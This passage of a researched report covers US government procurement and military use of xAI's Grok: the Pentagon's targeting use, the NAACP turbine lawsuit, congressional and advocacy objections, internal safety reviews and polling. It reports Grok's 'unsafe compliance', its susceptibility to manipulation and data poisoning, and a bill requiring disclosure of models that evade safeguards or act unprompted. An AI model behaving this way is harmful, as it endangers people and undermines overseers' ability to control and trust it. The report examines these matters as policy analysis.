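Grok was still not on GenAI.mil at the end of January, and it took another seven months to appear there. Classified access seems to have come sooner. By 16 March 2026, Warren was demanding information about a reported Pentagon decision to let xAI onto classified networks (Perlo, 2026, *Warren demands Hegseth share information about xAI's access to classified networks*). A court filing revealed that by June the military was using Grok in a targeting system on its top-secret network. So the Pentagon was using Grok for some of its most sensitive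 work before ordinary staff could use it on GenAI.mil for routine tasks. This may be because adding a model to an existing system for a limited group of specialists is simpler than opening it to three million people.

### The Stanley statement

That court filing was part of an air-pollution lawsuit. xAI trains and runs Grok at data centres in the Memphis area, which get electricity from gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, a federal law that lets private groups sue over alleged violations.

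*xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports the NAACP's claim that xAI installed at least 27 turbines without permits. The NAACP says the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that it needed no permits because the turbines sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year. The NAACP wants pollution controls, penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, and a court order stopping the turbines until xAI obtains permits.

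On 15 June the federal government tried to join the case and end it. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed by the U.S. Department of Justice, rests mainly on the department's reading of the Clean Air Act, which lets the government join any such suit. The department argued that the right to join includes a right to dismiss, because the law puts federal enforcers ahead of private ones, and that the Constitution supports this reading by giving the executive branch the job of enforcing federal law. It also argued that the lawsuit threatened the power supply for AI that the military uses, and attached a supporting statement by Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office.

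Stanley called Grok's continued availability "a matter of paramount national security". He counted it as one of four advanced commercial models able to support national security work, and one of only three suitable for the most important operations on secret and top-secret networks. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reported his warning that closing the power plant would leave xAI with less capacity to train and improve future versions. The Pentagon was therefore defending its access to future versions of Grok as well as the current one.

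Stanley cited Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran, as an example of Grok's usefulness. He said US forces had used over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, and he credited the "Grok Gov Model", the version the Pentagon uses, with greatly increasing efficiency.

It is hard to tell how much Grok contributed to the strikes on Iran. The military used the model inside Maven Smart Systems, its software for AI-assisted targeting. The Justice Department wrote that Grok, "through" Maven, had enabled the strikes. But SpaceWar's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, a copy of an AFP report, quotes Stanley's statement as saying that Maven enabled them. Maven is much more than a language model, so that wording doesn't establish Grok's share. AFP also noted that Maven originally ran on Anthropic's Claude, so Claude may have done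 some of the work that week.

Stanley listed targeting among the missions Grok supported, alongside intelligence, readiness and recruitment. Terrill noted that Stanley did not elaborate on how operators used Grok. A language model in such a system might summarise intelligence reports, draft the paperwork for a strike or suggest which target to hit first. Mistakes in a summary are serious, but people have more chances to catch them than mistakes in ranking targets during a fast-moving operation.

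He also said that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, or about 1.5 billion words (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). The figure covers all of Maven, and Terrill's report does not give Grok's share.

Stanley made the statement under oath, which is a good reason to believe that the military used Grok in this system. But the government was using his statement to persuade a judge that the country could not do without Grok, so he had a strong reason to stress the model's importance. The Justice Department also argued that the court had no role in reviewing why the government wanted the case dismissed. If the judge had agreed, Stanley's claims would have helped justify ending the lawsuit without anyone having to prove them.

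### The GenAI.mil launch and the autumn court rulings

The Department of War launched Grok on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, the same day as ChatGPT. Staff could choose between faster and more thorough answers, and they got customisable workspaces and "reusable playbooks" for repeated tasks. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, from the Air Force's Personnel Center, suggested that staff could now get "a first, second and third opinion" from the different products.

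Vincent reported that Pentagon officials had also meant to add Claude to the line-up, until a dispute with Anthropic over military uses led to the company's exclusion. An unnamed official told her that the department wanted to avoid becoming locked into a single vendor. That gives the Pentagon a reason to keep several suppliers even if most employees prefer one.

More than 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by the time of the launch, according to MeriTalk. Grok was not available on the portal before then, so the figure is not evidence of demand for Grok.

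On 12 October that year, xAI told a federal appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in a continuing conflict that it did not name. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), a post on a small blog, quotes the brief and notes that xAI cited statements already filed in the lower court. The brief therefore adds little independent support for what Stanley had said.

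On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's attempt to end the case. She allowed it to take part but ruled that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to dismiss the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days later, the government filed a new complaint asking her to declare that the case could not proceed over its objection (Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026)). On 30 October, she rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case, finding that the turbines were not exempt from permits as "mobile sources", Stan reported. The rulings did not impose penalties or shut the turbines down, but they left in place the threat to xAI's power supply that Stanley had described.

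### Did the scandals affect the purchases?

The table lists the main incidents and the next known step that the government took towards buying or using Grok.

| Incident | Next known step | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025: "white genocide" replies | 4 June 2025: GSA and xAI representatives meet | 3 weeks |
| 8 July 2025: antisemitic posts | 14 July 2025: Pentagon award of up to $200 million. GSA drops its planned deal, on a date not reported | 6 days to the Pentagon award |
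| September 2025: Grok names an innocent man as Charlie Kirk's killer | 25 September 2025: OneGov deal at 42 cents | Within the month |
| 31 December 2025 to 8 January 2026: surge in sexualised images | 12 January 2026: Hegseth says Grok will join GenAI.mil | 4 days |
| July 2026: Grok Build found to be uploading whole repositories; uploads stop on 13 July | 31 August 2026: Grok joins GenAI.mil | 7 weeks |

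No scandal kept Grok out of government for long. Officials had often made their decision before the scandal broke, though, so the short intervals don't prove that they saw each scandal and chose to go ahead anyway. Hegseth's speech came four days after X restricted the image tool, but the Pentagon had signed the underlying agreement in December, before the surge began. Still, the Pentagon twice went ahead with an announcement when it could have waited for the outcry to pass.

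GSA's withdrawal is the best evidence that a scandal affected a purchase. Wired linked it to the July posts, and GSA then tried to reproduce the problem before making a deal. Even so, xAI was delayed by only a month or two, measured from OpenAI's OneGov deal in August.

Grok was due on GenAI.mil in January 2026, the month of the image scandal, but arrived seven months late. A technical or administrative delay seems more likely than Pentagon concern about the scandal, because ChatGPT arrived on the same day as Grok. Officials had said in December that ChatGPT would also join the portal soon, and it had no comparable scandal. The Pentagon could, however, have had separate reasons for delaying each product.

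It is even harder to separate Musk's effect from Grok's. GSA reacted to things Grok had written, and it tested the model, not Musk. Musk's quarrel with Trump offers a rough test of Musk's own effect, but the evidence is mixed. During the quarrel, the Pentagon made its award and GSA dropped its deal. GSA then announced a new deal four days after the two men shook hands. Grok's July posts also came during the quarrel, so the timing doesn't clearly show whether the posts or the quarrel changed GSA's mind.

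By 2026 the Pentagon also had few alternatives. If Stanley was right that only three models were suitable for its most sensitive networks, an official who disliked Musk or distrusted Grok would still have had a practical reason to keep it. A list of purchases also leaves out the agencies that never bought Grok, and an official who left it off a shortlist because of Musk would have had no reason to announce that.

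## Who objected to the contracts, and did it change anything?

Republicans joined Democrats in condemning what Grok wrote in July 2025, but the letters challenging the government's decision to buy it came from Democrats. On 11 July Representatives Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, and Josh Gottheimer and Tom Suozzi, both Democrats, led a letter to Musk about the antisemitic and violent posts, according to *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm Over Grok* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025). Bacon wanted Musk "to fix & to address why this happened", the Nebraska Examiner reported. Later that month Senators James Lankford, a Republican, and Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, led a similar letter to xAI, according to Latin Times. Its 16 signatories called xAI's failure to prevent hate speech "reckless, unacceptable, and antisemitic", according to *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Colleagues Demand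 Answers about Grok’s Blatant Antisemitic Language on X* (Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper, 2025).

xAI answered the House members in August. In a letter that Jewish Insider obtained, the company blamed an "unintended update", and its head of legal affairs called the posts "a bug, plain and simple". That is consistent with the account xAI had published in July.

### Democrats question the Pentagon award

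The Pentagon announced its award to xAI three days after Bacon's letter. Ten Jewish House Democrats then wrote to Hegseth to ask whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the Pentagon's version of Grok, what would prevent unauthorised changes, and whether the department had audited the model (Jewish Insider, *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown*, 2025). These were good questions because the Pentagon could have answered them by listing who had permission to edit the system prompt. The lawmakers also objected to Musk himself, whom they called an "unaccountable CEO with clear extremist predilections".

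Gottheimer signed this letter as well as the one he had led with Bacon. No Republican signed it, but it came from a group of Jewish Democrats, so the lack of Republican signatures is weak evidence of what Republicans thought. A Senate letter from early 2026 is stronger evidence. Hickenlooper, who had signed the bipartisan letter to xAI, and five other Democrats questioned Hegseth's plan to run Grok on Pentagon networks, according to the Office of Sen. Jon Ossoff's *Sen. Ossoff, Colleagues Launch Inquiry into Department of Defense’s Use of AI*. No Republican joined them. Republicans could criticise a chatbot for praising Hitler at little political risk, but criticising Hegseth's purchase meant opposing the administration.

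Elizabeth Warren's letter of 10 September 2025 raised a wider range of concerns: Grok's false and antisemitic answers, the possibility that Musk had gained from his government job, and the use of data. She saw no sign that the contract stopped Musk from using what xAI learned about national security or his competitors, according to her office. Using that information could give him an advantage that would make it harder for the Pentagon to change suppliers later. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, whether it had gone through a "DOGE review", and who would be accountable if Grok failed.

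DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI* reported that a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the department replies to members of Congress directly. It added that no public contracting records had appeared for any of the four AI companies with these awards. Warren's press secretary confirmed that she had written only about xAI, not about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

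Warren's complaint about Musk's government job could apply only to xAI. The missing records and unclear testing plans applied to all four companies, but she raised them only about xAI. She had criticised Musk for years, so her view of him probably affected which contract she examined first. That doesn't make her questions wrong, and the Pentagon could have answered some of them by publishing the scope of work.

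### The campaign to make OMB remove Grok

Outside Congress, the main opposition came from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. On 28 August 2025, it and 31 other organisations asked OMB, the White House budget office, to bar Grok from federal work. Axios (2025) observed that most of these groups opposed many of Trump's policies but were relying on his July 2025 order against "woke AI", which requires language models that the government buys to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

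Public Citizen (2025) listed Grok's "white genocide" replies, its statements questioning the Holocaust death toll and its climate-denial talking points as evidence that it met neither requirement. The groups also made the procedural complaint that OMB guidance directs agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot properly reduce its risks, yet nobody had published an evaluation of Grok. This was the stronger argument, because it is easier to verify whether an agency has published an evaluation than whether a chatbot is neutral.

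In the same letter, Public Citizen argued that agencies should trust no large language model until Congress passed robust legislation, so it did not want the government to replace Grok with a better chatbot. Officials could therefore dismiss the campaign as general opposition to AI, but that wouldn't answer the point about the missing evaluation.

Four weeks after the letter, GSA announced the 42-cent deal. The groups wrote again on 29 October, citing testimony from Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. Rosen had confronted him in a Senate hearing with examples of Grok's antisemitism, and he agreed that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". When another Democrat, Ed Markey, showed him a post in which Grok described itself as trained to be conservative, Kratsios said that a model that wasn't truth-seeking or accurate would violate the order.

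Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) called this an official acknowledgment that Grok's outputs broke the rules, but Kratsios did not go that far. He condemned particular outputs and described what would follow if a model failed the standard, without saying that the version on sale to agencies had failed it. Still, his answers made it hard for the administration to argue that the order covers only left-wing bias.

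By their third letter, on 2 February 2026, the groups had added the sexualised images to their objections. Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) asked OMB to suspend Grok, investigate how agencies came to buy it, and disclose any safety tests. OMB had not told agencies to stop using it.

### Warnings from inside the government

Government staff had been making some of the same complaints privately. On 27 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* described warnings within the National Security Agency (NSA), GSA and the Pentagon about Grok. The newspaper relied largely on unnamed people but also quoted GSA's report. In their statements to the paper, GSA and the Pentagon did not dispute that the warnings existed.

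The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks, did the earliest review. In a classified study in November 2024, it examined several language models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Anthropic's Claude. Because the study predates Grok 4 and the scandals of 2025, it cannot have been a reaction to them, and it is weak evidence about the models the Pentagon used in 2026.

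The Pentagon's AI office had also declined to pursue Grok during the Biden administration. Its concerns included weak safeguards and the difficulty of tracing Grok's training data. People familiar with the decision added that xAI had not red-teamed the model enough.

A GSA team that tested how readily Grok produced unsafe answers concluded that its failures were part of "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". "Unguarded" presumably means with few or no added filters or safety instructions. An agency would normally add some, so the finding doesn't show how Grok would behave in a well-built government product. But much of that product's safety would depend on those additions, and xAI had repeatedly lost control of Grok's instructions in 2025. GSA approved Grok 4 for agencies that year, and it is unclear whether the team's report drew on the tests behind that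 approval or on later ones. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* adds that GSA officials found the model susceptible to manipulation.

Other government testers found Grok more vulnerable than its rivals to data poisoning, in which someone plants false or slanted material in the data a model learns from. An enemy who knew that xAI trained on certain public posts could publish thousands of false ones for Grok to learn from. Musk had made this easier by inviting X users to help train Grok, and Warren's office noted that some responded with conspiracy theories.

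The team under Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, sent memos up the chain of command questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. Johnson left in mid-February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. In his public farewell, he praised his staff and did not mention Grok. The Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had three of its ten posts filled that month, according to an audit described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

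The warnings in the newspaper's account were about security, safeguards and reliability, not Musk's politics, so they are harder to dismiss as partisan than the letters from Congress. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, also doubted Grok's performance. He told the paper that Grok and its competitors were not "peers" across all the capabilities the department needs. Some officials did see a use for Grok's tendency to go along with requests, because it was good at playing an enemy in war games.

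Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA official, replied that the agency had tested Grok under its normal procedures and stood by its decision to keep it on the purchasing schedule. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, called xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies" and looked forward to deploying Grok, but did not address the safety complaints. Musk and xAI did not respond to the paper.

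Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) noted that the warnings came before the Pentagon agreed, that same week, to use Grok in some of its most sensitive work. The Pentagon probably went ahead partly because xAI had accepted its terms, which allowed any lawful use of the models, while Anthropic had refused them and insisted on limits. Those terms fitted Hegseth's demand for systems without "ideological constraints".

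### From Grok to all military AI

Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again on 15 March, about the classified agreement. She asked for a copy of it, the Pentagon's communications with Musk, and an account of how the department had dealt with the NSA and GSA findings. She also asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through the test and evaluation process it uses for other acquisitions. She mainly feared a leak of military secrets, and pointed out that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google searches in 2025. That kind of leak could hardly happen on a classified network, which is separate from the internet, but her question about testing was harder to dismiss.

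After that, letters from Congress focused less on Musk. Ten days later, six Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft about safeguards for military AI, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026).

Warren widened her inquiry on 6 July. On 1 May, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, to use their technology on classified networks. Warren complained that it had revealed almost nothing about the terms except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She wanted the full contracts and asked how xAI's February terms differed from those of May.

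The Pentagon said publicly that it signed so many suppliers to prevent "vendor lock". Warren suspected another purpose, pressuring Anthropic to drop its limits. Both could be true. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one withdraws its product, but it doesn't make any one supplier's model safe, and an analyst can still get a wrong answer from Grok despite the seven other contracts.

By September, lawmakers were worried about errors that had reportedly already happened. Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate panels for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending, cited two press reports. According to one, an AI targeting system relied on outdated map data for a strike in Minab, Iran. According to the other, US forces called off an operation after false information, possibly invented by AI, got into an intelligence report. IANS's *Senators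 seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that the senators wanted inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate both cases and look for others. It added that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure.

The senators did not blame Grok. Maven had also used Claude, and old map data would mislead any model. The letter therefore supports a general complaint about military AI, and counting either incident against xAI would be unfair without evidence of which model was involved.

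On 29 October, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, raised concerns about Trump's use of Grok. They cited reports that he had spent hours talking to Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025, and had asked it how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. They wanted a closed-door briefing by 11 November on the White House's contracts, security and record-keeping, according to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026). They argued that Trump's questions and Grok's answers were presidential records, which the law requires the White House to keep. Trump would not have needed a procurement contract for that conversation, so even a perfect purchasing process would not have prevented it.

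### The bill of October 2026

In October a Republican finally sponsored a measure that could affect xAI's government work. Jim Banks of Indiana and Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Within 180 days of its passage, the defence secretary would have to issue rules requiring large AI contractors to report on their security (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

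Companies would have to disclose who has access to a model's weights and training, any theft or sabotage, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior after discovering that it was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their earlier information was still accurate.

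The sponsors had different reasons for backing the joint bill. Banks talks mostly about spies, and Fox reported that he was particularly concerned about Chinese nationals working in American AI labs. Gillibrand wanted "commonsense guardrails" on military AI. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), she had already introduced a much tougher bill that had the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines and would also have barred most autonomous lethal weapons. The joint bill seems to be the part of her programme that a Republican worried about China could accept.

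It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. Whether that includes xAI could depend on how the Pentagon calculates a deal's value. The ceiling on xAI's 2025 agreement was above that threshold, but the department had reportedly committed far less at first.

If the bill did cover xAI, it would probably require a report when an employee secretly rewrote the system prompt of the Pentagon's version of Grok, as someone did with the public chatbot in May 2025. It might not require one if Musk ordered the same change, because a company's owner isn't an intruder. The bill would therefore deal with only part of what the House Democrats had asked in 2025.

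The bill had not become law when Vincent described it on 8 October. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The annual defence policy bill is a faster route, and Fox described the reporting requirement as something Banks had worked on in that bill. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) received a proposed amendment with a related provision, under which the defence secretary would give AI contractors voluntary guidance on insider threats.

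### Investors and foreign governments

SpaceX had its own reasons to worry about Musk's reputation. Its prospectus warned about souring relations with the Trump administration and about looking too close to Washington. Warren feared that Musk's influence had won xAI a contract, while investors had to consider what would happen if he lost that influence. Neither warning in the prospectus was about what Grok writes.

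Foreign governments acted mainly against the public chatbot and X, as with the temporary blocks in Southeast Asia. In February 2026 a European Union privacy regulator began investigating X over the sexualised images, NBC News reported, and Musk dismissed similar moves by the Paris prosecutor's office as "a political attack". These actions did not determine whether ministries could buy Grok. A country could block the public version and still buy a separate version for its civil servants, much as the US government bought Grok while California was investigating it.

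### Which objections had an effect?

GSA dropped its planned Grok deal in July 2025 after the antisemitic posts, before most of the letters arrived. GSA leaders then told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the purchasing schedule as soon as possible, according to Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, which summarises a Wired report based on an internal email. Grok 3 and Grok 4 later reappeared through a reseller, apparently before Trump and Musk shook hands in public in September, so Musk had support in the White House even while the two men were still estranged. The posts delayed the civilian deal, and political pressure probably helped shorten the delay.

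Internal warnings had longer-lasting effects. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the NSA review discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. GSA also kept Grok off its USAi site, largely because of safety concerns. Officials followed instructions to add xAI's logo to the site in early 2026, but the model was still missing at the end of February. Unlike the letter-writers, the staff who ran these reviews had a say in whether a particular system went live, but they could not stop the Pentagon's leaders from approving Grok for classified work.

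The letters from Democrats and from Public Citizen's coalition had no visible effect on any purchase. OMB did not suspend Grok. Wilkinson reported that by October 2026 the health department, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management were using it to varying degrees. The Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's application for FedRAMP High, the programme's strictest level of security approval. The letters may have made officials more careful in ways that outsiders can't see, but the Pentagon expanded Grok's role after each of Warren's first two letters.

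Grok has been less successful with the employees who are supposed to use it. Wilkinson noted that it had struggled to win over workers at some agencies. Reuters, as summarised by The American Bazaar, also found little operational use in Washington and reported that some officials had doubts about Grok's reliability and authorisation. A former official quoted there called government procurement "risk averse", which would favour established suppliers whatever people thought of Musk. Low use might reflect the scandals, or just Grok's late arrival and shorter list of security approvals.

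The letter-writers will soon have more power. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Garcia is due to chair the House Oversight Committee, according to Bardella (2026), in *Trump World Threatens Prosecution. Democrats Answer With Preservation Orders*. From January he will be able to subpoena documents that the administration could previously decline to provide. The White House counsel has warned him that the promised subpoenas "may cross the line into blatant criminality", so getting xAI's contracts could still take a court fight.

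## Do people's views of Musk affect whether they accept Grok in government?

An owner effect is a change in someone's judgement of an AI product caused by their view of its owner. The letters from Congress can't establish one for Grok, because the people who signed them objected both to Musk and to Grok's failures. Polls can't establish one either. They can show that people who dislike Musk also dislike Grok, but some of those people may dislike Grok because of the sexualised images, and others may dislike Musk because of them. An experiment could separate these causes, but nobody seems to have published one that does so for Grok.

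### Polls on Musk and Grok

The most direct survey evidence comes from *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) by Slingshot Strategies, a political consultancy rather than an academic pollster. Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, Slingshot asked 1,087 US adults open-ended questions, recorded their spoken answers, then transcribed and sorted them. It concluded that people judged Grok mainly by their existing opinion of Musk, and much less by the chatbot itself.

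People's views of Musk probably do affect whether they accept Grok in government to some extent, but Slingshot's question almost guaranteed that answers would reflect those views. It told respondents that Musk owned xAI and then asked, "What do you think about Elon Musk owning Grok?" Anyone who answered had to talk about Musk, and someone who had never used Grok had no other basis for an answer. One respondent, a 75-year-old Democrat from New Jersey, replied that "anything Elon Musk owns is problematic". Her answer is good evidence of what she thinks of Musk, but it would have been the same whatever xAI made.

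A fairer test would leave Musk's name out of the question for half the sample. Slingshot came close with another question, which listed six AI companies and their products, including xAI and Grok, but not their owners. Most people had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Among those with an opinion, xAI and Palantir, a data-analysis firm that works for the military, drew the most negative mentions. Strong feelings, which were common when the question named Musk, were therefore rare here. This is consistent with people's views of Musk affecting their views of Grok, but the two questions differed in other ways too, and some people would have thought of Musk without a reminder.

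Slingshot's own figures also don't fit well with its conclusion. It sorted reactions to Musk's ownership on a scale from positive to negative, with 25% of respondents in the band at the positive end and 15% in the "strong negative view" band. Musk himself is much less popular than that. If opinions of Grok simply followed opinions of Musk, more respondents should have been at the negative end. But sorting spoken answers is different from asking people to tick a box, so the mismatch could come from the method.

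Slingshot then asked about the sexualised images. Its question presented estimates of at least 1.8 million images of women and more than 23,000 of children as fact. The largest group of answers, 34%, expressed outrage and disgust, and 13% of respondents had not heard of the incident. Slingshot wrote in its summary that the reaction "crossed normal dividing lines", but the summary gave no figures by party, and the only reaction it quoted came from a Democrat.

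YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) provides the missing party figures on the general issue. It surveyed 1,133 adult citizens online from 8 to 10 January, at the height of the image scandal, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. Asked whether AI tools should be allowed to make "undressed" images of real adults, 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans said no. But only 8% of Democrats had a favourable view of Musk, against 67% of Republicans. Since most people in both parties objected to the kind of thing Grok had done, the scandal could explain a drop in support for Grok without views of Musk playing a part.

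Across the whole sample, 34% viewed Musk favourably and 54% unfavourably. YouGov also asked how much influence people wanted him to have in the Trump administration, and 52% chose none at all. Only 13% of Republicans wanted him to have a lot, so many people who like Musk don't want him to have that much power. But the question was about his personal influence, and someone could want Musk out of the White House and still be content for the army to buy his software. Some respondents may also have marked Musk down because of what Grok was doing the week of the poll, in which case Grok was damaging Musk's reputation rather than the reverse.

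### How unusual is Musk?

Young adults distrust Musk on AI about as much as they distrust other technology bosses. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a CNBC and Generation Lab survey that asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". Seventy percent did not trust Musk, compared with 71% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and 69% for Sam Altman of OpenAI. Alex Karp of Palantir was the most distrusted, at 81%.

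Musk stands out more for how many people have an opinion of him. In a January 2026 poll published by Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 44% of respondents had no opinion of Altman and 18% had none of Zuckerberg. In YouGov's survey that month, only 13% answered "don't know" about Musk. The two polls used different samples and slightly different answer options, but these differences are too small to explain the gap between Musk and Altman. Most people have already made up their minds about Musk, while a critic who brings up Altman's politics has to explain to nearly half the audience who he is.

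Opinions of AI companies that Musk doesn't run have also become more partisan. In the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a one-point difference in 2024 (Axios, 2026). The party gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and Musk's X. Since Trump returned to office, Republicans have warmed to most AI companies relative to Democrats. A party gap in opinions of Grok would therefore be weak evidence that people judge Grok by its owner, because OpenAI has a party gap too, even though Musk is in a bitter feud with the company.

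Pollsters often ask about the AI industry's leaders as a group. On 13 November 2026, YouGov asked about the leaders of "major AI companies" in general in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026). This helps track the industry's reputation over time, but the question doesn't separate Musk from other leaders, so the answers can't show whether people's views of him affect whether they accept Grok in government.

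### Polls on AI in the military and federal agencies

No public poll appears to have asked whether the Pentagon, or any other part of the government, should use Grok. The closest polls ask about military AI without naming a developer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the strongest of these because it phoned randomly chosen numbers instead of relying on volunteers from an online panel. It surveyed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Of those surveyed, 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. They were almost evenly split on using AI in surveillance for security purposes, with 45% in favour and 44% against.

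The party splits in the Quinnipiac and YouGov polls are more informative side by side.

| Question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of Musk (YouGov, January) | 8% | 26% | 67% |
| Want Musk to have no influence in the administration (YouGov, January) | 83% | 52% | 22% |
| AI tools should not be allowed to "undress" real adults (YouGov, January) | 83% | 77% | 80% |
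| Support AI selecting military targets (Quinnipiac University, March) | 20% | 36% | 56% |
| Support military AI surveillance (Quinnipiac University, March) | 30% | 44% | 61% |
| Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac University, March) | 20% | 21% | 19% |

Democrats and Republicans trust AI's information equally little, but Republicans are 36 points more supportive of letting it choose targets. The gap must therefore come from something other than trust in the technology. Republicans may be more comfortable with military force, or with this president commanding it. The question didn't mention Musk or Grok, so if a future poll finds the same gap on using Grok for targeting, Musk's name may have added nothing to it.

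Support also depends on how much detail the question contains. When Slingshot asked about AI in war in general terms, respondents leaned against it. When it described the military's account of the Iran campaign, in which AI had helped to identify over 2,000 targets, more people supported this use than opposed it. The wording helped raise support because it included the military's claim that the pace would have been impossible without AI. The question did not name the AI. In June, two months after the survey ended, Cameron Stanley said in a court statement that a version of Grok had played a part in the same campaign. Some respondents had therefore approved of work that Grok may have helped with, and nobody knows how many would have answered differently if the question had named it.

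Several polls from early 2026 asked about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on military use of its AI. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February. In that survey, 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to bar uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% disagreed. Only 21% favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons, and another 49% supported research on them. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reported that 53% of voters did not think the government should be able to force companies to give the military unrestricted access. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), nearly half of voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth.

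Demand Progress is a campaign group with a position on the issue, so its wording deserves some suspicion, but its result is close to ITIF's. These answers matter for Grok because xAI accepted the terms that Anthropic refused. A voter could object to xAI's contract because of those terms without knowing who owns the company.

Opinion on military AI can also depend on what other countries do. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but 53% supported it if other countries developed them first. The Pentagon's spokesman appealed to that feeling when he called xAI a "national champion". This argument might outweigh dislike of Musk for some people, but no poll has tested that.

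Evidence on civilian agencies is thinner. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, described voters as "deeply skeptical" of multi-billion-dollar federal AI contracts, which seems to be the closest any pollster has come to asking about government purchases of AI. Grok's 42-cent deal is far smaller. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found majorities of Democrats and independents doubtful about government policy on AI, with Republicans divided. When YouGov's *AI* (2026) asked 1,099 adults in the spring whether they trusted AI to make unbiased decisions, 32% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount, and 56% not much or not at all. In October, YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) asked about a chatbot "run by the federal government", again without naming a developer.

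Most people also know little about what agencies are buying. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March how closely they were following news about the government's AI programmes, and 15% said very closely. Many respondents to a poll on Grok in the Pentagon would first learn about it from the question. Their answers would depend heavily on the sentence or two of background it gave, including whether it mentioned Musk.

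### An experiment on warnings of political bias

The best experimental evidence concerns ChatGPT. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT would persuade people less if they had just read that it was biased against their party. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, and analysed responses from 2,144 of them.

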